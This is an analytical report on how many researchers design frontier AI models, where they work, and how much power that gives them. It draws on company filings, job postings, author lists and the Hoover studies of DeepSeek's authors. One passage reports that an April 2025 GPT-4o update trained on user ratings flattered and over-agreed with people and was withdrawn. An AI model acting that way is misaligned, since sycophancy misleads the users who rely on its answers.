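# How few people design frontier AI models, where they work, and what power this gives them

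## The claim, and what has to be counted to test it

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability at a given time. Frontier labs are the companies, or divisions of companies, that train them. The few frontier labs include OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, Google DeepMind in London and DeepSeek in Hangzhou. Commentators and people in the industry often say that a few thousand researchers, mostly in Northern California, China and the United Kingdom, decide how these models work and what they learn to do. They tend to conclude that a very small group holds power over matters that concern everybody.

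The claim covers how many people design frontier AI models, where they work and what power this gives them, and each part could be true without the others. A workforce may be small but spread across the world, or large but concentrated in one city. Even a small workforce in one city may be following someone else's instructions, in which case a headcount is a poor guide to who holds power.

### Who has said it, and with what figure

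The claim has no single traceable origin. The investor Ian Hogarth gave an early version with numbers in his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, on how states would compete over machine learning. He thought perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of AI research, perhaps 70,000 could understand their work and help commercialise it, and 7 billion would feel the effects. He gave no method, and the repeated sevens suggest he meant rough orders of magnitude.

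Later figures are mostly lower and rest on word of mouth. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist writing in early 2025 passed on one technologist's guess that "maybe 100 people" knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and added that the number had since grown. Reuters asked eight people for a story that Gulf Times reprinted, and their answers ranged from a few dozen to around a thousand. The entrepreneur Naveen Rao spoke of "only a couple hundred people", a remark that supports the argument of Blaze Media's *Just hundreds of people control earth's future. What do they want?*. Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, wrote of perhaps a few hundred without naming a source. It is hard to tell how independent these numbers are, because the same guess may be circulating among a small group of founders and investors.

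Other writers use similar numbers for different groups of people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a hedge fund, wrote that a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, could see what was coming, as Fortune (2025) recounts. The technology critic Tristan Harris, quoted in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), warned of six people, all heads of companies, determining the future of eight billion. New York Magazine chose 26 people for an issue titled "So Few People, So Much Power". They include investors, analysts and shapers of opinion as well as researchers, according to a Greek summary, Newmoney's *Οι αφανείς ισχυροί της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* gives no number and describes the people who decide how AI gets built as "a small group of technologists".

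OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave two very different figures in one interview. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) reports that a CNBC presenter asked him about the size of the small group companies were fighting over. Altman replied that the companies were betting on a "medium-sized handful of people" to find the remaining ideas, then said that tens or hundreds of thousands of people were probably capable of such work. The answers are compatible because the first was about the people companies are trying to hire and the second was about everyone who could do the job. Altman also had a reason to stress the larger number, because Meta was then offering his staff enormous sums to leave.

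None of these writers names all three places. Hogarth observed that only the United States and China had AI companies of the largest size, and he singled out Britain because of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. Lizka Vaintrob, in an overview for the training organisation BlueDot, put the top labs in the United States and the United Kingdom. She used the 2023 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which credited the United States with 16 significant machine-learning systems, the United Kingdom with 8 and China with 3. Her overview is out of date, because in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones. People seem to have combined these accounts in conversation to produce the version with a few thousand researchers in three places.

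### What there is to decide

The claim covers two kinds of decision, which affect the finished model differently. One kind sets the model's architecture, meaning the parts of its network, how they connect and how information flows through them. The other sets the training objective, which is the score that training is meant to improve. Training does this by adjusting the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, step by step.

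Nearly all frontier models are based on the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers in sequence. In each layer, the model first updates each token's list with information from other tokens, then runs each list separately through a small network.

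The gathering step is attention. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of each token it can look back on, which gives one raw score s per token. It converts these scores into weights that add up to 1 (the weight of token j is exp(s_j) divided by the sum of exp(s) over those tokens), then adds up the values in those proportions. In the sentence "Marta lit the stove because she was cold", a well-trained model can put a large weight on "Marta" when processing "she". The weights come from parameters set during training, without anyone writing a rule for pronouns.

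Mixture-of-experts changes the other half of the layer. Designers replace the single small network with many parallel ones, called experts, and add a router that picks a few of them for each token, so the model can have far more parameters than it uses at any moment. According to DeepSeek's report, its V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Using all of them would take roughly eighteen times as much arithmetic per token. Users notice a choice like this mainly through the model's price, speed and ability. It has little direct effect on what the model says about a medical symptom or an election.

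Training objectives are much more directly relevant to that. A frontier model is trained on several, in phases. In the first and longest phase, it predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and the penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, including voices no company would want to sell.

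Labs then train on preferences. People, or other models, compare two answers to the same request, and the lab trains a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred answer higher. The lab then adjusts the main model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. For tasks with checkable results, the reward can simply depend on whether the sum is right or the program passes its tests. Some labs also use a behaviour document, a written account of how the model should act, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. A lab can have a model grade answers against this document, so that what a small group of people wrote affects the score.

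Changing a model's training objective can change how it treats users, even without a new architecture. In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o with an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said the extra reward had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check.

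Besides an architecture and an objective, today's models embody interface choices, business models and political priorities, according to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026). People outside research may well decide some of these.

### Four groups of people

"A few thousand" could refer to any of four groups, each smaller than the last. The largest is everyone with the skills to do machine-learning research, wherever they work now. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, from January 2025, counts people by training rather than current job, because a machine-learning graduate in finance could move to an AI company. The count depends heavily on which subjects are included. American universities awarded 205 doctorates in "artificial intelligence" in 2022 and another 1,484 in "computer science", so including computer science raises the yearly count about eightfold. Counting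 degrees also misses people without one, such as the researchers OpenAI has hired straight out of high school.

The next group is all the staff of the frontier labs. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* cites a figure of more than 11,000 for four labs, from the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai. Research staff are the employees who design, run or analyse model research, not those in sales, product and support. The smallest group makes the main design choices for a given model: its architecture, data and objectives, and how much computing power each idea gets.

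| Group | Who belongs to it | Published figures that come closest |
|---|---|---|
| Wider talent pool | Everyone with the skills to do machine-learning research | 70,000 (Hogarth, 2018); tens or hundreds of thousands (Altman, in Ma) |
| All staff of frontier labs | Everyone the labs employ, including sales and legal staff | More than 11,000 at four labs (Mint) |
| Research staff | People who design, run or analyse model research | The "few thousand" of the claim, if it is right |
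| People who settle the main design choices | Those whose decision fixes the architecture, data and objectives of a model | No direct count; guesses about rare know-how run from a few dozen to about a thousand (Gulf Times) |

The groups don't nest perfectly. A lab's lawyers are on its staff but lack the skills that define the wider pool, and a chief executive may settle a design question without being a researcher. But the order of the groups by size should still hold. This is why one person can count a hundred people and another a hundred thousand, and both can be right. They are applying different filters: skill, employer, job, and a say in the decision.

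The guesses in the last row deserve some suspicion. "Maybe 100 people" was an estimate of how many people know how to make such a model, but readers easily mistake it for the number who decide what the model will be like.

The relevant group depends on the question. The wider pool matters for whether a new country or company could catch up. A strike or mass resignation would depend on the research staff. To find out why a model flatters its users, one would look for the people who chose the reward.

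### Expertise, labour and authority

Expertise is knowing how to build a model, labour is doing the work, and authority is the right to make binding decisions about what gets built. Hogarth's own comparison with the atomic bomb shows how much the groups of people who have the expertise, do the labour and hold the authority can differ. Few physicists could design a bomb, and he lists names such as Fermi and Szilard, but the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people within three years. The authority belonged to the US government, which at first ignored Szilard and later decided how to use the weapon. Counting the physicists would have given a fair idea of how many people had the expertise, but a misleading idea of how many did the work and who made the decisions.

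People disagree about how much authority scarce expertise gives researchers. The Brookings commentary argues that it gives them a lot. Labs cannot easily replace their best researchers, so those researchers can push back against military contracts, demand protection for whistleblowers and influence how a model is tested. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, the staff threatened to leave en masse and got him back. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same scarcity, arguing that concentrated talent strengthens the few organisations that can afford it.

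Both effects are probably real, but the Altman episode is weaker evidence of researchers' power than it looks. The staff acted together, which is rare, and used their leverage to return authority to a chief executive. The Brookings author also concedes that company leaders control the training budgets and that others replace employees who resign in protest.

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among them. Few groups could have more expertise, and these employees do much of the labour, yet they asked the government to help make a slowdown possible. They asked because competition makes companies and countries unwilling to slow down alone.

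In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang argue that chief executives face the same difficulty. Even if all of them agreed to slow down, the US and Chinese governments would each still have reason to fear that restraint would favour the other. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on global AI governance, a few private companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards, but states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves. On that view, Harris's six people have a great deal of authority, though a government could still overrule them.

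### Measuring concentration

Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or concentration index, to measure how unevenly a group is spread over companies or places, which headcounts cannot show. The index is the sum of the squares of each company's or place's percentage share of the group. It is 10,000 (100²) if one company or place has the whole group, and 100 if a hundred have 1% each.

Suppose that five labs employ a total of 1,000 research staff: 400, 300, 200, 50 and 50. Their shares are 40, 30, 20, 5 and 5%, and the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 25 + 25 = 2,950. Five labs of equal size would score 2,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index shows that about 3.4 equal-sized labs would produce the same score. For comparison, the US merger guidelines of 2023 classify a market as highly concentrated above 1,800.

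Suppose that the two largest labs are in the same city and the others are each in a different city. The shares by city are then 70, 20, 5 and 5%, and the index for the same 1,000 people rises to 5,350. The index therefore depends on how people are grouped. Google DeepMind, for example, is one holder in a count by company but several in a count by city, because it has offices in London and California. The index doesn't depend on the total number of people. If every lab had a hundred times as many staff, the index by company would still be 2,950.

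## Company records: how many people work at frontier labs

Frontier labs together employ more than 20,000 people, and perhaps a quarter to a half of them do model research. The total comes from company records of very uneven quality. The estimate of the share doing research depends heavily on assumptions, because few labs publish a breakdown of their staff by type of work.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

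Anthropic's headcount is the most reliable of any American lab's because it comes from the registration statement the company had to file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it could sell shares to the public, and false statements in such filings carry legal penalties. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, Anthropic reported about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose AI newsletter examined the filing closely, gives the same 5,300. The number also agrees with Anthropic's revenue per employee over the previous twelve months, which was above $6.6 million, since $35 billion of revenue divided by 5,300 people is about $6.6 million.

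Headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, which implies roughly 2,000 staff a year earlier. At that rate, a lab's staff grows by 64% in six months, so even a recent figure can be badly out of date.

OpenAI's figure is older and less well sourced. In March 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the company had 4,500 staff and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. OpenAI would need to add about 375 people a month, net of departures, to meet that target. Most of the new hires were to go into product development, engineering, research and sales, which gives little indication of how many would work in research.

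The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary hint at how many of its staff work in research. In 2025 it had an average of 110 employees, total staff costs of £258 million, and research and development costs of £117.8 million (Ingham 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). If all the research and development money went on staff, it would make up 46% of the staff bill, equal to the cost of about 50 average employees. The number of researchers could well be lower, since share awards accounted for £168 million of the bill and senior researchers probably received a large part of them. The subsidiary also does commercial work for the group, and its mix of jobs may differ from the parent company's. It has grown since then, and OpenAI had roughly 200 people in London by April 2026, when it signed a lease on an office with room for 544.

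### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's UK company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, has to publish accounts, but its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 contain no headcount. Other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, employ the workforce directly and charge the UK company for it. The UK company's staff and related costs rose from £826.2 million in 2023 to £1,011.9 million in 2024.

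We can't work out DeepMind's headcount from that bill, because it includes costs other than pay and we don't know how much DeepMind pays per person. The bill would cover about 2,000 people at £500,000 each, or about 440 at £2.3 million each, the average cost of OpenAI's UK staff in 2025.

Google's main UK business publishes its headcount, which City AM reported fell from 7,422 to 7,029 in 2024, but this includes sales, cloud and engineering staff as well as any DeepMind researchers on the same payroll. FutureSearch's *What will DeepMind Technologies Limited's reported average UK headcount for FY2027 be*, a forecast, starts from an estimate that DeepMind has roughly 1,000 to 2,000 people in the UK. That seems plausible, though it is a forecaster's working estimate rather than a company disclosure.

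The Wikipedia article *Google DeepMind* gives about 6,000 employees in 2025 for the whole lab, which is split mainly between London and California. Any total for the industry depends on this number, and Wikipedia is a weak source for it.

Headcounts also don't show some of the most important changes at a lab. In August 2026 Google reorganised its AI leadership, and Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals and other senior researchers left to found a company called Discovery Loop. FutureSearch treats each departure as significant, but the effect on a count of DeepMind's UK staff as trivial. Google may have lost a lot of expertise that month without a visible drop in headcount.

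### Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese labs

Meta Superintelligence Labs had just under 3,000 people after it cut about 600 jobs in October 2025, according to press reports. That figure, now more than a year old, includes product and infrastructure teams as well as researchers.

SpaceXAI's headcount is harder to compare with its rivals' because the company, formerly called xAI, hires its own data labellers, who write and grade examples for training. Most labs buy this work from outside companies. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found 27 open labelling roles at SpaceXAI in March 2026 and no dedicated ones at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. Two labs doing the same research could therefore differ by hundreds of employees if only one of them employs its own labellers.

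Two Chinese companies, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax, have disclosed more about their staff than most American ones. Both gave staff numbers in the prospectuses they wrote for investors before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Close to three-quarters of employees at each company worked in research and development: about 660 of roughly 880 at Zhipu in mid-2025, and about 280 of 385 at MiniMax in September 2025.

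That share is an upper limit on research staff, because companies usually also count engineers who build apps and customer systems in research and development. The two companies probably still have a higher proportion of researchers than OpenAI or Anthropic, which have large sales teams.

DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, are private companies, and Alibaba's Qwen is a team inside a much larger company. None of them has to publish a headcount for its model research. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model credits about 200 people, which gives some idea of the scale.

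### Epoch AI's staff database

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, keeps a public database of AI companies' revenue, funding, computing costs and staff. Epoch takes its numbers from company statements and established news outlets, and looks for counts of full-time, permanent employees.

Each number has a confidence rating. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) defines a "Confident" figure as a specific one from a primary or official source. A "Likely" figure comes from credible secondary sources, such as news reports. An "Uncertain" figure comes from a weaker source or a claim that is in significant doubt. By those definitions, Anthropic's 5,300 would count as Confident and OpenAI's 4,500 as Likely.

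The ratings describe how good a source is, but even a good source can measure something slightly different from the number of staff on a given date. One entry in the database gives OpenAI 52 staff on 31 December 2016, with the rating Confident. The figure comes from the OpenAI nonprofit's tax return, which counts everyone employed during the calendar year, including anyone who joined in January and left in June. This hardly matters with 52 people, but at a large lab with high turnover the difference could be hundreds.

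A bigger difficulty is that the entries cover different kinds of unit, which You and colleagues sort into whole companies, whole AI divisions, single divisions or roles, and contractors. Of the 40 staff counts in the database in September 2025, 16 named a particular division. For Google, Epoch AI uses the staff of Google DeepMind, and it warns that this figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Many OpenAI employees do support work, and people doing the same jobs at Google may be outside the AI division. A division's count can also miss people who work on AI research or products in other parts of a large company. Alibaba is missing from the database because too little data is available, so a total drawn from it would leave out the Qwen team.

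This may explain part of the difference between published totals. The figures above for Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind alone add up to 15,800, while Mint cited a Glass.ai count of "more than 11,000" at four labs. Growth since that count would explain some of the gap, and a different rule about whom to include could explain the rest.

### What job postings reveal about the mix of staff

Labs rarely break down their headcounts by job, so some analysts have studied the openings on the labs' careers pages instead. Denain and Hutcheson, writing for Epoch AI, classified the open roles at the leading labs in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both, and over the previous year its share rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Many of these jobs are technical. Roles helping customers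 use AI made up 11% of all openings at Anthropic and 17% at OpenAI.

Applying the research shares directly to headcounts would give about 640 researchers at Anthropic and 315 at OpenAI. Both results are almost certainly too low, because job openings show whom a company wants to add. A lab that started with researchers and later built a sales force will advertise mostly for salespeople, even though it still employs its researchers. Denain and Hutcheson also point out that a single listing for a "Research Engineer" might produce one hire, ten or none, and that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet. Labs also recruit well-known researchers without advertising the job.

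The research share also depends on which jobs count as research. *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an anonymous tally from May 2026, counted 70 openings at OpenAI in model infrastructure, the systems on which models train and run. The tally's other figures imply about 670 openings in total, so infrastructure made up around 10%. If the same proportion held in March, adding infrastructure to Epoch's research category would raise OpenAI's research share from 7% to about 17%.

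There is a case for counting people who build infrastructure or manage projects as research staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its staff use AI agents, uses "researcher" for any member of the research organisation, including people in these roles. By that definition, a lab's research staff could be twice as large as its number of scientists.

Epoch AI now archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's job adverts daily, according to its *Leading AI companies*. The archive should make it easier to see how long each research role stays open, but a listing that stays up for months could mean that the company keeps hiring for the role or that it has failed to find anyone.

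### An estimate of research staff

We can still make a rough estimate by multiplying each lab's headcount by a low and a high guess at the share who are research staff, then adding up the results.

Anthropic's growth gives a way to set its range. Let N₀ be the headcount at the end of 2024 (940) and N₁ the headcount in September 2026 (5,300). Let r be the research share of the original staff and h the research share of the 4,360 people added since. If original and newer staff leave in the same proportions, or hardly anyone leaves, the research share now is

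(r × N₀ + h × (N₁ − N₀)) / N₁.

In the low case, 30% of the original staff and 12% of the additions do research, where 12% is research's share of openings in March 2026. This gives (282 + 523) / 5,300, or about 15%. The low case probably understates h, because sales made up a smaller share of Anthropic's openings a year earlier. In the high case, 60% of the original staff and 30% of the additions do research, which gives (564 + 1,308) / 5,300, or about 35%. The same range seems reasonable for OpenAI, which sells similar products to similar customers.

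The range for DeepMind is higher, at 40% to 70%, because it can rely on Google's existing sales organisation and needs far fewer salespeople of its own. The range still allows for DeepMind's product engineers and operational staff. Meta's lab does more product work, so its range is 30% to 60%, though this is a guess. For Zhipu and MiniMax, the high case counts everyone in research and development, and the low case counts half of them.

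SpaceXAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Qwen team are counted together as 3,000 people, which is an assumption and not a reported figure. The share who work in research is put at 20% to 60%. This range is wide because including SpaceXAI's labellers would lower the share, while the small Chinese teams would raise it.

| Lab | Headcount used | Research share | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,300 (September 2026) | 15–35% | 795 | 1,855 |
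| OpenAI | 4,500 (March 2026) | 15–35% | 675 | 1,575 |
| Google DeepMind | 6,000 (2025) | 40–70% | 2,400 | 4,200 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 3,000 (October 2025) | 30–60% | 900 | 1,800 |
| Zhipu and MiniMax | 1,265 (mid to late 2025) | half or all of R&D staff | 470 | 940 |
| SpaceXAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Qwen | 3,000 (assumed) | 20–60% | 600 | 1,800 |
| Total | about 23,000 | | about 5,800 | about 12,200 |

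The total depends much more on the research shares than on the headcounts. Raising every share from its low to its high value more than doubles the total with the headcounts unchanged. Replacing OpenAI's 4,500 employees with the planned 8,000 adds about 500 people to the total in the low case and 1,200 in the high case. Doubling the assumed 3,000 would add between 600 and 1,800.

DeepMind's share affects the total most, changing it by up to 1,800 people, and it is applied to the least reliable of the large headcounts. If DeepMind had 4,000 employees instead of 6,000, its contribution would fall to 1,600 to 2,800 people. An official figure for DeepMind's research staff would therefore improve the estimate more than new data on any other lab.

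The popular figure of "a few thousand" loosely fits the low case, and it fits better for a narrower list of labs. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind alone come to about 3,900 in the low case and 7,600 in the high one. Excluding researchers who don't work on frontier models would lower the numbers further, since DeepMind and OpenAI, for example, both have robotics programmes. But several of the headcounts are more than a year old, and the labs have probably grown. The total for all the labs is more likely to be between 5,000 and 15,000 than 2,000 or 3,000. The popular figure is about the right order of magnitude, but it could easily be too low by a factor of three.

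### Counting only those who touch architecture or objectives

Most research staff do not choose a model's architecture or training objective. They may build tests, study how a finished model works, or keep thousands of chips running. If one in ten worked directly on these choices, the estimate would shrink to between about 600 and 1,200 people. That would overlap with the upper end of the guesses Reuters collected, but the one-in-ten share is arbitrary, and headcounts cannot provide a better one.

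A proper count would need records from inside the labs. An investigator could list everyone who, in the year before a particular model's release, changed the files that define its network, its mixture of training data or its rewards. The list would miss people whose experiments persuaded colleagues to make a change. It would include engineers who typed in a setting on someone else's instructions and, now that AI agents write much of the code, people who had only approved an agent's work. The investigator would also need the experiment logs, the minutes of the meetings that settled disagreements, and the names of those who could veto a change.

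Such a list would probably be short for architecture, since a lab settles on one design for each large training run and very few people need to agree on it. Many more people shape the objectives. Labs now train models in large numbers of reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with built-in scoring. Whoever writes the scoring rule decides a small part of what training rewards. Denain and Hutcheson found that Anthropic was hiring for one team that builds these environments and manages outside suppliers, and for another that makes long, realistic ones. OpenAI was hiring researchers to develop training methods that use simulators and synthetic feedback.

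It is unclear which of the outside suppliers' workers to count. A contractor who writes the scoring rule for a coding task shapes the model's objective more directly than most of a lab's own researchers do. So does a labeller whose preferences train the reward model, though each labeller contributes a tiny fraction of the data and usually follows the lab's written guidelines. Including all of them would raise the total well above the number of research staff and add many people who appear in no lab's headcount. The total would be much smaller, possibly a few dozen people per model, if it included only those who write the guidelines, approve the environments and set the weight of each reward.

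## Author lists: how many people are credited with a model

Most frontier labs publish a technical report with each new model, and many of these reports include a list of names. These lists are the closest thing to a public record of who worked on a particular model, which company headcounts don't show. But each lab has its own rules about whom to include, and some labs have changed their rules from one report to the next.

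### From eight authors to several hundred

*Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, has eight authors, who described their contributions as equal and the order of their names as random. A footnote lists what each of them did, so a reader can trace a piece of the architecture to one or two people. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing the older recurrent networks with attention, Noam Shazeer proposed the formula for computing it, and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent long days on the software.

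*DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists 318 people, 270 under "Research & Engineering" and 48 under "Business & Compliance". Xu and Lin come first only because the list is alphabetical by first name. Asterisks mark ten people who had already left DeepSeek. The company had more than 300 employees by the time of the release, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek hires 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, application*, so the list covers roughly the whole company.

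Other labs pick out a smaller group. *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a report on one of Google's open models, lists 28 core contributors before a much longer alphabetical list. *Atria Dawn* (Guo, Gui and colleagues, 2026) lists two project leads, then 34 core contributors, then everybody else. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) instead sorts people by task, under headings such as pretraining, vision, and reinforcement learning and alignment.

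Some lists don't show who did more. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Lu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists its contributors in random order. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses alphabetical order, which puts Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, between Jitendra Harlalka and Anja Hauth. Anthropic publishes its system cards, the long documents on a new Claude model's abilities and risks, under the company's name alone, so this kind of evidence is missing for one of the largest labs.

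Citations often leave out names as well. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) credits its predecessor to the "Gemini Team", and DeepSeek's references credit the Qwen3 report to "Qwen". DeepSeek's entry for Kimi K2 names about 100 people in alphabetical order but stops at Wang. The full list must be longer, since the entry includes nobody called Xu, Yang, Zhang or Zhou.

Most of the DeepSeek counts below come from *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. Zegart and Johnston also counted the people credited in the system card for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The count for DeepSeek's coding model comes from the title page of *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which lists all the names.

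| Model | People named | Smaller group within the list |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | 156 | 105 in research and engineering |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (June 2024) | 39 | 4 core contributors |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | just under 200 | 28 core contributors |
| OpenAI o1 (December 2024) | 265 | not counted |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 197 | 148 in research and engineering |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 194 | 18 core contributors |
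| Kimi K2 (2025) | more than 100 | not counted |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | about 260 | 212 in research and engineering |
| DeepSeek-V4 (April 2026) | 318 | 270 in research and engineering |
| Atria Dawn (September 2026) | more than 100 | 36 project leads and core contributors |

The totals are a poor guide to how many people it takes to build a model. DeepSeek's first paper, in January 2024, had 86 authors and separately acknowledged another 53 people, mostly data annotators. Forty of those 53 became authors on later papers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei et al., 2025) lists 27 people under "Data Annotation", but the V4 list has no such category and hardly any of their names, though somebody presumably still did that work. The research and engineering count is easier to compare over time, and it rose from 212 in V3.2 to 270 in V4 (CafeF, *Bí ẩn DeepSeek*).

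A paper's author list can differ from the one in its online catalogue entry. For the R1 report, Zegart and Johnston found nine people who appeared in only one of the two.

### Who worked on architecture and objectives

DeepSeek's research and engineering category is too broad to show who designed a model, because it includes people who worked on the architecture, the first phase of training, reinforcement learning, chips and internal software. A few narrower counts exist.

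The R1 report has the best author list for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made R1 by using large-scale reinforcement learning to train an existing model to reason, so its core contributors were probably close to the choice of rewards. The report lists 194 people, 18 of them as core contributors. The coding model had four core contributors among 39 people: Qihao Zhu, Daya Guo, Zhihong Shao and Dejian Yang. According to the text of the Hoover study, all four were also core contributors to R1, but the study's table of names marks only Guo as one.

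DeepSeek sometimes publishes a separate paper on one part of a model's architecture. Five people wrote the 2024 paper on load balancing, a method that stops a mixture-of-experts router from sending too many tokens to the same few experts. Twenty wrote a paper on manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which change how information passes from one layer to the next. The first phase of training has no comparable paper, and no label in DeepSeek's reports, so nobody outside the company can count the people who designed it.

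These groups range from four people to the 36 leads and core contributors of Atria Dawn. This weakly supports the idea that a few dozen people make the main choices for a model. Each lab uses its own definition of "core", and a core contributor may have worked hard on something that somebody else chose. A complete model also combines many components, and the groups that worked on them only partly overlap.

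The lists leave out people at other companies whose ideas are in the model. DeepSeek-V4 uses SwiGLU, a design for the small network inside each layer. SwiGLU comes from a 2020 paper written solely by Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper with seven others. He therefore influenced V4's architecture, though he had no authority over the project and is not among its 318 listed names. DeepSeek's work on hyper-connections also builds on an earlier paper by eight other researchers.

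### The Hoover Institution's studies of DeepSeek

Zegart and Johnston wanted to know where DeepSeek's researchers had trained and worked. They took five papers published between January 2024 and January 2025, from the company's first language model to R1, and found 223 authors. Of these, 31 had contributed to all five papers, and the study calls them the Key Team. Another 50 were on four papers, 64 on three, 55 on two and 22 on one. (These add up to 222, one short of the total.)

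They could establish affiliations for 201 authors. Of those, 111 (55%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and all but four of the 201 had been at one at some point. Only 49 had any American affiliation, and for 31 of them it lasted just one year.

In June 2026 Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart published an update through the Hoover Institution that added the V3.2 and V4 papers, raising the number of authors to 356. They again found 31 people on all the papers, which now numbered seven. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers in China, including ten of the Key Team. Among authors who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China. The 80 people with some American affiliation were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each.

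The update draws two conclusions for American policy, that the United States trains researchers who then leave and that China produces frontier researchers who never needed to go there. The data support the second conclusion much better than the first. Everyone in the sample had worked on a model for a company based in Hangzhou, so unsurprisingly most of those who had been abroad were back in China. A Chinese researcher who moved to California and stayed at Google could not have been in the sample. A similar study of Google's authors might well find that most Chinese researchers who go to the United States remain there. The 70.3% figure describes DeepSeek's recruits and can't be used to estimate how many researchers return in general.

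Long author lists also inflate citation figures, because a paper with 200 authors adds its full citation count to each author's record, including those of staff in business and compliance. The median rose from 249 to 681 in a year, and the update acknowledges that DeepSeek's own popular papers explain part of the increase. The rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that DeepSeek had hired more established people.

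### How reliable the career records are

Both studies depend on OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications. According to the 2025 study, Zegart and Johnston looked up each author, downloaded the institutions listed on that person's publications for every year since 1989, and used a program to put them in order. Someone with papers from Peking University, then Stanford, then Peking University again would count as having moved from China to the United States and back.

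The method can only find people who have published. In 2025, 12 of the 223 authors had no usable profile and another ten had no institution on record. Those ten averaged 4.4 publications, so they were probably early in their careers. By 2026 the share of authors without known affiliations had risen from 10% to 24% (85 of 356).

That is enough to change the main result. The share with wholly Chinese careers would be 65% if all 85 had spent their careers in China, and 41% if none had. The true figure is more likely to be above 53.5% than below it, because young researchers with few publications have had less time to work abroad. But there is also some bias in the other direction, because a person who took a master's degree in Boston without publishing there would look as if they had never left China.

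Mistaken identity may be a bigger problem. OpenAlex must work out which papers share an author, and many different Chinese names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet. The V4 list contains two people called Yao Li. The Atria Dawn report has a Rui Wang among its core contributors and another among its contributors. DeepSeek's lists also switch between initials and full names, and Z.Z. Ren in V3.2 is probably Zhizhou Ren in V4. Lucca (May 2026) reported cases of different people sharing one identifier in *Significant errors in author information*, a discussion among OpenAlex users.

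Several results in the 2025 study look like errors of this kind. It lists DeepSeek authors as currently affiliated with Boston Children's Hospital, a drug company in Princeton and a health provider in Florida. These authors probably just share names with people who work there. The study also lists Bingxuan Wang among those who moved to the United States and stayed. *DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026), a Chinese article on why so few of the company's staff leave to found start-ups, reports that Wang was on DeepSeek's team throughout this period and joined Tencent in late 2025.

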